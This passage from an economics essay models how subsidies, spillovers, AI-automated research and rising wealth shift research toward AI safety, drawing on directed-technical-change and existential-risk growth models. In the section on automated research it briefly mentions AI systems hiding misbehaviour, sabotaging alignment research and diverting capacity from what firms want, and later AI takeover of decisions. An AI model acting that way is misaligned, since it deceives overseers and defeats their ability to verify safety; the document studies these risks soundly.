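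The subsidy is as high as 26 times profits because the safer approach's profits are small. In this model, a tenfold technology gap gives the riskier approach about 22 times the sales of the safer one, and profits are proportional to sales. The subsidy has to make up that difference, plus some extra for researchers who doubt that anyone else will switch. The total is of the same order as what the researchers would have earned from the riskier approach.

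Each period of delay doubles the gap, and the requirements grow with it, as the next table shows. The last column gives the number of periods that AI services need after the switch to improve as much as they would have in one period without it.

| Gap at the start | Ratio of sales, riskier to safer | First subsidy | Periods of subsidy | Periods to match one period of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
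| 5 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 22 | 26 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 54 | 67 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 137 | 171 | 6 | 6 |

One period of delay thus raises the first payment from 26 to 67 times profits and adds a period to the programme. The lost progress may be a larger obstacle than the payments. Starting from a gap of 10, the output of AI services roughly doubles during the four subsidised periods, whereas it would have increased about fifteenfold without the switch. Society then has about a seventh of the AI services it could have had, and any developer or country outside the programme has a strong reason to continue with the riskier approach.

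The hazard also remains when the subsidy ends, because the riskier approach still supplies about 28 percent of AI services by volume. That share falls to about 9 percent one period later and keeps falling, because an elasticity of 3 makes the two approaches strong substitutes.

Rapid progress also makes researchers' expectations about each other more important. In the energy example with the same elasticity, these expectations barely changed the necessary subsidy. Here the subsidy is 26 times profits if researchers expect nobody else to move and 16 times if they expect everyone to. With an elasticity of 10 and the same ratio of sales, the technology gap is only about 1.7, and a single period of joint work would take the safer approach into the lead. Researchers who expect the others to move would then need no subsidy, while those who expect to move alone would need nearly 700 times their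 profits. If two kinds of AI were such close substitutes, a credible agreement among the leading developers could do as much as a very large subsidy.

The weak point of this version is its assumption of two separate technology stocks. A solar panel and a gas turbine have few parts in common, but a safer AI system would probably use the same chips, much of the same data and many of the same training methods as a riskier one. It would also have to do the same jobs well enough for customers to accept it. Most current safety research tries to make the leading systems behave better rather than to build a rival product of this kind.

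### Safety as a component of a useful system

On this view, safety and capability are complements, so more of one does not make up for a lack of the other. A very capable AI agent that sometimes deletes a customer's files is worth little, and so is a reliable agent that can do nothing. *From AGI to ASI* similarly argues that alignment difficulties could hold back capability, since developers cannot make full use of uncontrollable systems for deployment or automated research. This view also fits *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, where customers pay more for access to a safer model.

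If developers earned the full value of both kinds of research, scarcity would keep the two in balance without help. The difficulty is the low private share of safety research. Suppose the share is 0.1 for safety, the developer earns the full value of capability advances, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. The reward for safety research relative to capabilities research is then

0.1 × (S/C)^(−1/3)

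where S is the stock of safety technology and C is the stock of capability. Researchers divide their time between the two when this equals one, which happens when S/C is 0.1 cubed, or 0.001. Scarcity has to raise the reward tenfold to offset the low private share. Because the reward rises only with the cube root of scarcity, safety must become a thousand times scarcer relative to capability before enough researchers return to it.

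The low private share changes the ratio of safety to capabilities at which the two stocks settle, but not how researchers divide their time in the long run. Once the ratio reaches 0.001, both stocks grow at the same rate and half of all researchers work on safety. If the stocks start out equal, nearly everyone works on capabilities until the ratio is close to that level. A very small safety field is therefore compatible with safety and capability being complements, and may mean that safety is not yet scarce enough for the market to pay for it.

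Profits are a tenth of the full value, so a subsidy of nine times profits closes the wedge. If the subsidy is permanent, the long-run ratio of safety to capability rises from 0.001 to 1. This rise takes about ten doublings of the safety stock, during which most research goes to safety.

When the subsidy ends, the reward for safety research drops back to a tenth of the reward for capabilities research, and researchers leave the field. The benefit fades slowly, because the safety stock stays constant while capability grows. The ratio of safety to capability halves with every doubling of capability and returns to about 0.001 after ten doublings. (If periods are as long as a full doubling, some researchers come back after about six doublings, and the decline slows near the end.) A shorter subsidy gives a proportionally shorter benefit. Five doublings of the safety stock raise the ratio from 0.001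 to about 0.03, and five doublings of capability then undo the gain.

Whether a slow fade is good enough depends on how much safety each level of capability requires. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, describes this requirement as a curve and treats two views of the problem as special cases. People who speak of solving alignment imagine a moment after which investment in safety can stop, so the curve becomes flat once someone finds the solution. People who speak of a safety tax imagine a constant share of resources going into safety forever, so the curve keeps rising.

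How long a safety surplus lasts after the subsidy ends depends on how fast the safety requirement rises with capability. Suppose the subsidy ends when the safety and capabilities stocks are equal, and a tenth of the safety stock would then be enough to avert the risk. If the requirement rises in proportion to capability, the surplus lasts 3.3 doublings of capability. If it rises with the square root of capability, the surplus lasts 6.6 doublings. If it does not rise at all, the surplus is permanent, even though every researcher has gone back to capabilities. A temporary subsidy can therefore be enough for a once-and-done problem, even if it never reaches a tipping point. It can also be enough for an ongoing problem if the dangerous period ends before the surplus does.

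### How large is the private share?

The result is sensitive to the private share. If the share is one half, the long-run ratio is 1/8 and the benefit of a tilt fades after three doublings. If it is one quarter, the ratio is 1/64 and the benefit takes six doublings to fade. A larger private share reduces the need for a subsidy, but the ratio also returns to the market outcome faster once the subsidy ends, because it has less far to fall.

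Inventors rarely collect the full value of an invention. Grimaud, Lafforgue and Magne (2008), in *Climate change mitigation options and directed technical change*, assume that the market value of energy research is between a quarter and a third of its social value, based on earlier estimates for research in general. Capabilities developers also collect only part of the value of their research. This shortfall affects the direction of research only if it differs between the two fields, so the 0.1 in the example should be read as the share of value developers collect from safety research divided by the share they collect from capabilities research. For example, the ratio is 0.1 if they earn a thirtieth of the value of safety advances and a third of the value of capability advances.

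Some recent work supports a low relative share. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research has large spillovers and high upfront fixed costs, so firms do too little of it. The argument is weaker for small refinements that a developer can quickly build into its own product. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI agents that divert capacity from the work firms want them to do. Market prices can discourage this diversion, but less effectively when firms face a common risk. The private share is therefore likely to be highest for failures that a customer can trace to one developer, and lowest for failures that affect many firms together.

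*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu 2023) gives a general formula for such wedges. The market's ratio of two technologies differs from the socially best ratio by a factor of the wedge raised to the power σ/(1 − δσ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the groups of workers who use them and δ measures path dependence. Because of this exponent, modest differences in profit can cause large differences in technology. In the safety example without spillovers, σ is 2/3 and the exponent is 2, so a private share of 0.1 leads to a ratio of 0.01. The earlier figure was 0.001 because workers could move between the two technologies, which makes the outcome more lopsided. With a ratio of 0.01, the benefit of a tilt fades after about seven doublings.

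In Acemoglu's framework, profit margins also add to the wedge, because research goes too heavily into whatever sells at the higher markup. If developers can charge a premium for capability but must offer safety features at cost, the effective private share of safety is lower still. Prestige may also favour capabilities. Acemoglu suggests that many AI researchers consider matching human performance the most important and coveted kind of advance. That would draw researchers toward capabilities even if pay were equal, so a subsidy that only equalised profits would be too small.

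### Safety as clean-up

Safeguards that stop an AI model from helping to make a biological weapon protect everyone, but paying customers gain almost nothing from them. These safeguards resemble carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from a power plant's exhaust and stores it. Carbon capture doesn't improve the electricity, and nobody buys the stored gas.

Grimaud and colleagues include carbon capture in a growth model with separate research on energy efficiency, clean energy and capture. In simplified form, an advance in capture technology is worth

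(g + s) × (τh + f)

to its inventor each year. Here g is the private share, s is the research subsidy as a share of social value, τ is the carbon tax, h is the amount of carbon that the advance removes per year and f is its value to later capture research. If there is no tax and nobody expects one, τ is zero, and f is zero as well because later capture research will also be worthless. The subsidy then multiplies zero.

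When a component is scarce, its price rises, so the market eventually pays for it even if the private share is small. Clean-up differs mainly in that it has no price of its own, however scarce it is, so the market never corrects the shortage. In AI, legal liability for harm, fines, a safety standard that developers must meet before release, or compulsory insurance with risk-based premiums could take the place of the carbon tax.

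In a preliminary draft, Grimaud and colleagues simulate the effects of carbon taxes and research subsidies with a model calibrated to the world economy of 2005. Without any policy, nobody finances research on carbon capture. With the best research subsidies but no carbon tax, the money goes mainly to clean energy and capture still gets nothing. With the best carbon tax but no research subsidies, there is hardly any research either. Capture research becomes substantial only when the government uses both, reaching 17 percent of energy research budgets in 2100. Capture then removes about 14 percent of emissions. A strict ceiling on atmospheric carbon, which raises the tax much further, draws far more research into capture.

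Without a tax, a grant that pays researchers directly would still produce clean-up technology, since they wouldn't depend on its market value. But firms would have no reason to use it. *Against racing to AGI* points to a similar problem with tests for dangerous capabilities, which make up a large part of safety research: learning that a system is unsafe does little good if nobody can stop its development or release.

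When policy creates the demand for clean-up, the policy must last for as long as society wants the clean-up, and research may stop before the policy ends. Suppose a safeguard would save its owner the same amount in fines every year, the interest rate is 5 percent and the inventor keeps the rights indefinitely. If the government announces that the fines will end in ten years, a new safeguard is worth 39 percent of its value under permanent fines. With two years left, it is worth about 10 percent. A temporary rule therefore encourages research at first but loses most of this effect well before it expires. An upfront payment for research avoids this decline, although it does not ensure that anyone uses the result.

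How long clean-up is needed may depend on whether a safer approach can take over the market. *Evaluating Carbon Capture and Storage in a Climate Model* (2019) adds a carbon capture sector to the 2012 model and finds two kinds of best policy. In one, the economy moves to renewable energy, uses existing capture technology for a while and never develops it further. In the other, the economy keeps fossil fuels, and capture technology must keep improving indefinitely at about the same rate as fossil technology. At current cost estimates, the move to renewable energy is clearly better.

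For AI, the corresponding choice would be either to patch risky systems until a safer kind replaces them, or to improve safeguards as fast as capabilities improve for as long as people use risky systems. If no safer kind of AI turns out to be competitive, only the second option remains, and a temporary subsidy would suit it poorly.

Real safety research contains all of these elements. Reliability work is mostly a component, since customers notice the difference. Safeguards against misuse are mostly clean-up. Interpretability could be either, and it might one day make a safer kind of AI possible. A general subsidy for "safety" would probably go first to work that customers already value, because a subsidy proportional to profits adds the most money there. Work with the lowest private share would get the least.

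### When safety research builds on frontier capability

The model so far assumes that progress in capabilities does not help safety research, which is unrealistic. *Against racing to AGI* argues against a race, but it first sets out two reasons why alignment research may depend on frontier AI. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and powerful systems may be able to do alignment research themselves.

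In a footnote to the 2012 model, Acemoglu and colleagues consider the case where research in each sector builds on a mixture of both technology stocks. Their qualitative results still hold if, once clean technology is far ahead, the elasticity of substitution between the two stocks in the mixture is above one. This means that a leading clean technology must be able to progress on its own. They consider this condition natural for energy, since improving coal plants does little to improve solar panels. The condition may well fail for AI safety.

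Two examples show how, both with the safer kind of AI starting ten times behind the riskier one. In the first, research on the safer approach builds on the geometric mean of the two stocks. This spillover makes catching up much easier, cutting the first subsidy from 26 to about 5 times profits and the number of periods it is needed from four to two. Researchers stay with the safer approach, but its progress slows because research on the riskier approach has stopped. The safer stock grows by 150 percent in the second period, 60 percent in the third, 26 percent in the fourth and 12 percent in the fifth, and it never exceeds four times the riskier stock.

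Now suppose that research on the safer approach cannot build on anything beyond 80 percent of the riskier frontier, as might happen if researchers had to work out every safety method on a frontier system before transferring it. However long the subsidy lasts, once it ends, research on the safer approach is only about 94 percent as profitable as research on the riskier one, even if every researcher expects the others to stay, so they leave at once. A permanent subsidy of about 7 percent of profits would keep them if they trust one another to stay, and about 70 percent would keep them if they don't. A strong dependence on the frontier can therefore rule out a self-sustaining switch while making permanent support quite cheap.

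Spillovers may also run in both directions. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions may also make it more useful. Acemoglu models this with a δ below one. If workers cannot move between the two technologies, there is a tipping point only if δσ is above one, as in Hémous and Olsen's formula. Otherwise a temporary push has no lasting effect, because all researchers go to whichever field is behind and the economy returns to a single stable ratio of the two technologies in a finite time.

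With a product elasticity of 3 and machines earning a third of income, σ is about 2.3, so a tipping point requires δ to be above 0.43. Acemoglu's estimate of δ for car technology is 0.19, with a σ of 2.73. The product of the two is about 0.52, well short of the one needed for a tipping point. If AI were similar, the effect of a temporary subsidy for a safer approach would not last. But with a σ of 2.3 and a δ of 0.19, a permanent subsidy of 50 percent would raise the stable ratio of safer to riskier technology more than fivefold.

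If users can switch freely, however, an elasticity of 3 gives a tipping point even with the strongest spillovers (δ = 0), under the condition that Dechezleprêtre and Hémous derived for mobile workers. Switching AI models can be as simple as changing a setting in a program, but a company that has trained its staff and built its software around one system can't switch as easily. Ease of switching may therefore matter as much as spillovers.

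If safety is a component rather than a competitor, spillovers between the two fields reduce both the shortfall in safety and the effect of a temporary subsidy. With a private share of 0.1, an elasticity of 0.5 and mobile workers, the long-run ratio of safety to capability is 0.001 without spillovers but about 0.18 when each field builds equally on both, because capabilities research then also contributes to safety. With these spillovers, the benefit of a temporary subsidy fades after about two and a half doublings of capability, compared with ten without them.

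Faster capabilities research also leaves less time for safety work at each level of capability, so it isn't necessarily good for safety.

### When AI does the research

AI systems already do part of the research that improves them, which changes how productive each kind of research is. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Environmental Quality through Technical Change* (2024) adds this to the 2012 model by letting AI increase the size of each improvement by a factor I, which can differ between clean and dirty research. With k as before, the relative profit from clean research becomes

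Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (1 + γIc)/(1 + γId) × [(1 + γηcIcsc)/(1 + γηdIdsd)]^(k−1) × (Ac/Ad)^k

In this formula, AI both makes each new invention in a field more valuable and changes how fast the field's market grows within the period.

When the formula is applied to AI itself, the result depends heavily on which kind of research AI accelerates. In an example where the safer kind of AI starts ten times behind and every research attempt succeeds, a stock doubles each period without help from AI and quadruples if AI triples the size of each improvement.

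| Research that AI accelerates | First subsidy, as a multiple of profits | Periods of subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26 | 4 |
| Both equally | 33 | 2 |
| The safer approach only | 13 | 2 |
| The riskier approach only | 67 | 5 |

If AI speeds up both approaches equally, the first payment is somewhat higher but the programme is half as long. If AI speeds up only the riskier approach, the requirements are the same as if the technology gap had been twice as large. Waiting also costs more, because the gap now quadruples with each period of delay.

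AI may speed up capabilities research before safety research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to verify, such as making a model run faster, where researchers can time the model to check whether a change worked. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that researchers cannot directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI and must rely on proxies. Errors in AI-generated research may also be harder to find than human errors, and they may be correlated across a large body of work. Developers could then conclude that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is deliberately sabotaging the research.

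In the model, the measured safety stock could then grow faster than the true one. A government that stops the subsidy when the measured stock passes the tipping point might stop too early, and researchers would return to the riskier approach.

This difficulty affects some kinds of safety work more than others. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI researchers can reduce known alignment failures that have good tests. The study covers ten such failures and compares the results with the work of 28 people, each with at least a year of experience in technical safety research and a paper on the failure in question. It does not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and the results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. AI may therefore speed up measurable safety work about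 as much as capabilities research, but speed up other safety work less.

Where safety is a component, the effect of faster capabilities research partly corrects itself. Suppose AI makes capabilities research three times as productive and does nothing for safety research. With a private share of 0.1, the long-run ratio of safety to capability falls from 1/1,000 to 1/27,000. But because safety is then so scarce, three quarters of all researchers eventually work on it. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same mechanism within AI development. If a system needs two algorithms and AI can improve only one of them, progress speeds up briefly and then stalls until the other improves. Developers then have a good reason to turn their AI researchers toward the component that is holding them up. But they would do so to fix failures that limit sales, not to prevent harm to outsiders.

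The order in which AI takes over the two kinds of research also affects when a temporary tilt would be most useful. The safety tax is plausibly low for early systems, which have limited power to cause a catastrophe, and may be low again once much more capable systems have helped work out a general theory of alignment. The tax would then be highest in between. AI is also most likely to be far better at one kind of research than the other during this middle stage, because it can do some difficult tasks at a superhuman level but not yet others. A tilt that ends before this stage could miss the period when it is most needed. A tilt that begins during this stage has more compute to direct, because total compute is growing. In the scenario used by *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a constant 5 percent share amounts to twice as much compute after six months.

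Even a short head start for capabilities can be very costly if the two approaches are substitutes. If AI accelerates only the riskier approach for two periods and both equally after that, the technology gap grows from 10 to 160 in those two periods. A subsidy that begins afterwards must start at almost 1,400 times profits and last four periods, compared with 33 times profits and two periods if AI had accelerated both approaches from the beginning. Making safety research easier to automate during the first two periods would therefore greatly reduce the subsidy needed later, at least if progress in the model's safer approach can be measured well enough for AI to work on it.

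## Growth models that weigh safety against consumption

In the models above, a government decides whether to subsidize safety research, and whether to keep paying if a temporary subsidy is not enough. Other growth economists have studied how much consumption people would give up to reduce their risk of death, and found that the amount rises as people get richer. If so, economic growth could itself keep research tilted toward safety, even if there is no tipping point between the two technologies.

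### Why richer people buy more safety

In *Life and Growth* (2016), the economist Charles Jones divides ideas into those that improve consumption goods and those that save lives. A planner decides how many scientists look for each kind of idea, and how many workers turn each kind into products, to make a typical person's lifetime as good as possible.

The planner's choice depends on how fast the marginal utility of consumption (the satisfaction a person gets from one more dollar) falls. Let θ be the percentage by which it falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. If θ is 2, someone who consumes twice as much gets a quarter as much satisfaction from another dollar. The satisfaction from another year of life does not fall in this way, so people will give up more dollars for it as they get richer.

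In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times annual consumption per person. Under Jones's formula, doubling consumption would raise that ratio to 6.7 if θ is 1, 13 if θ is 2 and 25.5 if θ is 3.

A higher value of life does not guarantee more lifesaving research, because successful research leaves fewer deaths to prevent. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) shows that the split of scientists in the 2016 model depends on the death rate multiplied by the value of life. If consumption goods and lifesaving goods both grow by 1 percent, the value of life relative to consumption rises by about θ − 1 percent. The death rate falls by b percent, where b measures how effective lifesaving goods are. Scientists move into lifesaving research if θ − 1 is greater than b, and consumption then grows more slowly than it could.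 If θ is 1.5, a common central estimate, this happens only if b is below 0.5.

### A danger that grows with the economy

Growth does no harm in the 2016 model. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out, it only competes with safety for researchers. Aschenbrenner changes this by making consumption itself a source of danger, in a model that uses directed technical change explicitly. Scientists work on consumption or safety, each field builds on its own past ideas, and the hazard of a catastrophe that ends civilisation is

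hazard = constant × C^a / H^b

where C is total consumption and H is the total output of safety goods, such as protective equipment in laboratories and better locks on nuclear weapons. The exponents a and b measure how strongly each affects the hazard. Aschenbrenner presents the model as a formal version of Bostrom's differential technological development, since the hazard depends on how fast one kind of technology advances relative to the other.

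If consumption and safety both double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(a−b). When a is greater than b, an economy that always devotes the same share of its resources to safety becomes steadily more dangerous, and catastrophe is certain in the long run. Aschenbrenner thinks a is probably greater than b. Over the past century the danger seems to have grown even though spending on safety rose from almost nothing, but there are no good data on either.

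A planner can avoid this outcome by moving workers and scientists into safety as people get richer. If θ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls toward zero fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If θ is 1 or less, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero, so a catastrophe happens sooner or later.

There is also a case in which no allocation helps. In the long run, ideas accumulate only as fast as a growing population supplies scientists. Let r be the percentage by which safety goods per person grow for each 1 percent of population growth. Even if nearly everyone works on safety, the hazard keeps rising when

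(a − b)/b > r

or equivalently when a is more than 1 + r times b. Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range for r of 0.5 to 2, so catastrophe is unavoidable if a exceeds somewhere between 1.5 and 3 times b. Stopping growth doesn't help, because it freezes the hazard at a high level.

Aschenbrenner's main simulation sets a to 0.4 and b to 0.3, so a is 1.33 times b, which is close to this limit. Aschenbrenner suspects that r is near the bottom of its range, because research has sharply diminishing returns. If r is 0.5, lowering b from 0.30 to 0.26 makes catastrophe certain. Nobody has measured a or b, so we can't use the model to determine which side of the limit we are on.

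### The inverted U

When catastrophe is avoidable and θ is above 1, the simulated hazard first rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve. The best-known example is pollution, which can rise as a poor country industrialises and fall once its people can afford to clean up. Aschenbrenner sets today's hazard at 0.1 percent a year, with about 95 percent of workers producing consumption goods. The hazard keeps rising for a long time because the safety sector is too small to offset the economy's growth. Eventually people value their lives so highly that most workers and scientists move into the safety sector. In the simulation, the probability that civilisation survives from today onward is 19.3 percent.

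The planner first moves workers into producing more of the safety goods society already knows how to make, and only later moves many more scientists into inventing better ones. AI safety may not fit this order, since it has few proven safeguards to expand.

The decline is also slow. With the simulation's preferences, population growth of 1 percent a year and an r of 1, Aschenbrenner's formulas imply that the hazard eventually halves about once every 600 years. Data from the few centuries around the present would show only the rise, so they can't yet confirm the turning point.

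The philosopher David Thorstad, as relayed in the forum post *Summary*, objects that the model ties risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Without the link to consumption, he sees no strong reason to expect the curve to turn down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in a later paper also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, respond with a model in which technology directly raises the hazard. A planner can lower the hazard by giving up some consumption, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. Risk still follows an inverted U in this model.

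In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, today's hazard is again 0.1 percent a year, but the probability of survival is about 65 percent. Much of the difference arises because the hazard declines faster, by about 0.4 percent a year in the long run. The curve's shape is therefore more robust than its specific numbers. The planner also spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks, around 2049 if the simulation starts in 1949. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this potentially unappealing and show that a different hazard function removes it.

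### Why speed is a different question from direction

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the model to ask whether faster technological progress makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a society must pass through a range of technologies that carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is 39 percent if the passage takes 50 years and 22 percent if it takes 25. Stopping within that range is the worst choice, because any constant annual risk above zero eventually leads to catastrophe.

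Faster growth also makes people richer sooner, and so more willing to pay for safety. In the example with 65 percent survival, a sudden jump equal to ten years of technological progress raises the probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In Aschenbrenner's earlier model, doubling population growth to 2 percent for 30 years raises the probability from 19.3 to 20.8 percent, although it first raises the hazard for centuries. A boom followed by an equal slowdown, however, lowers the probability of survival by about 0.17 percentage points, because it adds danger without making anyone permanently richer.

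The argument is strongest for state risk, the danger from having a technology in the world. Transition risk comes from developing something new, like training an AI system whose behaviour nobody can predict. If each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, the speed of progress does not change the total risk. Jones's "Russian roulette" model, also from 2016, makes this assumption, and a planner in it with a θ above 1 eventually stops developing technology altogether. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, faster progress can increase the total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes the same distinction for AI, where slowing down adds months of exposure to existing models but does not change the danger of each step to a stronger one.

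Safety policy can make faster progress safer even when there is transition risk. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens costs the same whether it protects against ten risky experiments or one, so it is more economical when the experiments happen at the same time. The same is not true of protective equipment, because every laboratory needs it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore leave open whether speed raises or lowers transition risk overall.

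In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. The 2024 version limits its basic result to a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard advances together. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, presents the paper as an argument against slowing down whenever danger already exists, but that conclusion does not follow when only some technologies speed up.

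In their counterexample, the hazard equals A × (1 + t)^(−2), where A is the level of technology, t is time and the second factor represents safety measures that improve over time independently of A. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, total risk is finite and the probability of survival is about 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5 and safety does not speed up to match, total risk is infinite and the probability of survival is zero. AI that accelerates capabilities research more than safety research would cause this kind of unbalanced acceleration.

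Changing the direction of growth can also affect the danger much more than changing its speed. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, only about 5 percent of workers produce safety goods today, so moving one more worker in every hundred from consumption to safety would raise safety output by a fifth and reduce consumption by about 1 percent. By the hazard formula, this shift would reduce the danger by almost 6 percent, whereas 1 percent growth in both sectors would increase it by 0.1 percent.

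### How much risk is worth taking

Jones's "The AI Dilemma" models how long a society should use a technology that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society should continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the growth rate divided by the risk. The stopping point depends on θ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. With a θ of 1, the value of life rises so slowly that society continues for 40 years. Consumption increases 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is one in three. With a θ of 2, society stops after four and a half years, with 57 percent more consumption and a 4 percent risk. If the annual risk is 2 percent, society never starts, because a year of life is already worth more than the new threshold of five years of consumption.

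One important exception is AI that also cures diseases, because extra years of life do not lose value as people get richer. In slides from July 2025, Jones reports that a society with a θ of 3 would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction to halve ordinary death rates.

The same formula implies that society may take much of the benefit of safety research in the form of longer AI use. With a θ of 2, reducing the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent extends use from 4.5 years to 11. The total risk society accepts rises slightly, from 4.4 to about 5.3 percent. Safety research still makes people better off in this case, but mostly by letting them gain more of AI's economic benefits.

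### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and looks for the best level of spending on reducing its risk. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, this would be roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

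These figures show what safety would be worth if money could buy it, so the model adds a measure of how well the spending works. People choose how much to spend during a dangerous period, and a single catastrophe may happen at the end of it. If s is the share of income they spend, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 percent for the risk and 180 years of consumption for a life, the formula gives a share of about 1.8 percent.

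The full model assumes an initial risk of 1 percent, half of which spending cannot remove. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. The model also assumes that the dangerous period lasts ten years and that people place no value on future generations. Optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent.

Because nobody knows these values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges.

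| Assumptions | Average best share of GDP | Simulations with at least 1% | Simulations with no spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0–2%, no concern for future generations | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| Risk of 0–2%, modest concern for future generations | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Risk of 0–10%, no concern for future generations | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

In the published chapter, Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified in most scenarios considered. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it.

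These shares look too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income and removes two thirds of the risk, but Jones values removing the whole risk at only 0.6 years of income. The model appears to count ten years of spending as one. Counting all ten years has the same effect on the main example as dividing the risk by ten. People would then spend nothing at a risk of 1 percent, about 1 percent of GDP at a risk of 2.6 percent, and 8.3 percent of GDP at a risk of 5 percent. Far fewer of the simulations in the first row would reach 1 percent of GDP.

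The case for large spending therefore depends on the risk being higher than Jones's starting value, or on research being more effective. A higher risk is not an extreme assumption, since Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare scenarios for the arrival of AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work. They similarly conclude that a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and may prefer not to build such AI at all if the risk cannot be brought to zero. As in Jones's AI Dilemma paper, this reluctance to build depends on an upper limit to the satisfaction people can get from consumption. Without that limit, the gains from extreme wealth can outweigh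 the risk, although the planner would still pay a lot to reduce it.

Growiec and Prettner infer that the world invests alarmingly little in AI safety. The corrected arithmetic above is a reason for some caution about this conclusion, because a high value of safety justifies a large budget only if the spending reduces the risk.

### Who plays the planner?

All of these results assume a decision-maker who weighs the full benefit of safety against its cost. Aschenbrenner concedes that real societies probably won't do this, because protection from a global catastrophe is a public good. People benefit whether or not they pay for it. A country with a tenth of the world's population, acting alone, would have to spend ten times as much per person as the whole world would for the same reduction in risk, and most of the people it protected would live elsewhere. A private developer has even less reason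 to pay, because it receives only a small share of the benefit.

Aschenbrenner defends the assumption as what good institutions would aim for, given voters who care more about the present than the future. The inverted U therefore describes what is possible rather than forecasting what will happen. If the share of resources going to safety never changes, the hazard in the same model rises forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also acknowledge that poor policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of faster growth, though they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. They cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that current policy is far from optimal.

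Rising wealth may also increase concern for safety too slowly for AI. If θ is 1.5, Aschenbrenner's formula implies that doubling consumption raises people's concern for safety by about 41 percent. Five years of ordinary growth at 2 percent a year would raise it by only 5 percent. If AI pushed growth to 10 percent, five years would raise it by about 27 percent, but the danger would arrive at the same time as the wealth. A far-sighted planner would therefore spend on safety before the boom. Growiec and Prettner expect that an AI takeover of major decisions would be irreversible, in which case a society that waited until it was rich could be too late.

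Average wealth matters less if a few people make the decisions. Jones notes that poorer people have more to gain from growth and would reasonably accept larger risks for it than richer people would. The people who run AI companies may have different preferences from either group. In the July 2025 slides, Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are not very averse to risk.

A temporary tilt toward safety has a less lasting effect in these models than in the clean energy model, where support can end once the favoured technology is far enough ahead. Here, scientists stay in safety research because society keeps paying them, and a head start in ideas gradually matters less. Suppose a temporary programme doubles the stock of safety ideas, and that later discoveries depend only on the number of scientists. By the time the stock would have grown tenfold without the programme, the programme has made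 it only 10 percent larger. If safety goods improve in proportion to ideas and b is 0.3, the hazard is 19 percent lower at first but only about 3 percent lower by then. The programme still raises the probability of survival, even after its effect on the hazard fades, because it makes a catastrophe less likely in the early years.

Growing wealth could make the tilt toward safety permanent if institutions turn people's willingness to pay for safety into research funding. Liability rules and public research grants could do part of this. Jones ends the slides by asking whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Safety research uses the same chips, so the tax would make it more expensive too, and the government would have to redirect research mainly through how it spent the revenue. That revenue would grow with spending on chips, so the safety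 budget could expand alongside AI without a new political decision each year.

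## Models of competing firms, uncertain harm and policy instruments

The planner in these growth models knows how dangerous each technology is and decides how much research goes into safety. In a market, firms decide this by comparing profits, and a regulator who wants to change their decisions may not know which line of research is harmful. Economists have begun to model both problems for AI. Their results depend mainly on who bears the harm, how people learn about it and how rivals respond.

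### Who would pay for safety

A travel agency that uses an AI chatbot loses money if the chatbot gives customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models a provider that sells AI access to several competing firms of this kind. The AI lowers the firms' production costs, but accidents damage their reputations or lead to penalties. The provider bears none of these losses directly. It decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. Each firm can add its own safety training before deciding how much to produce.

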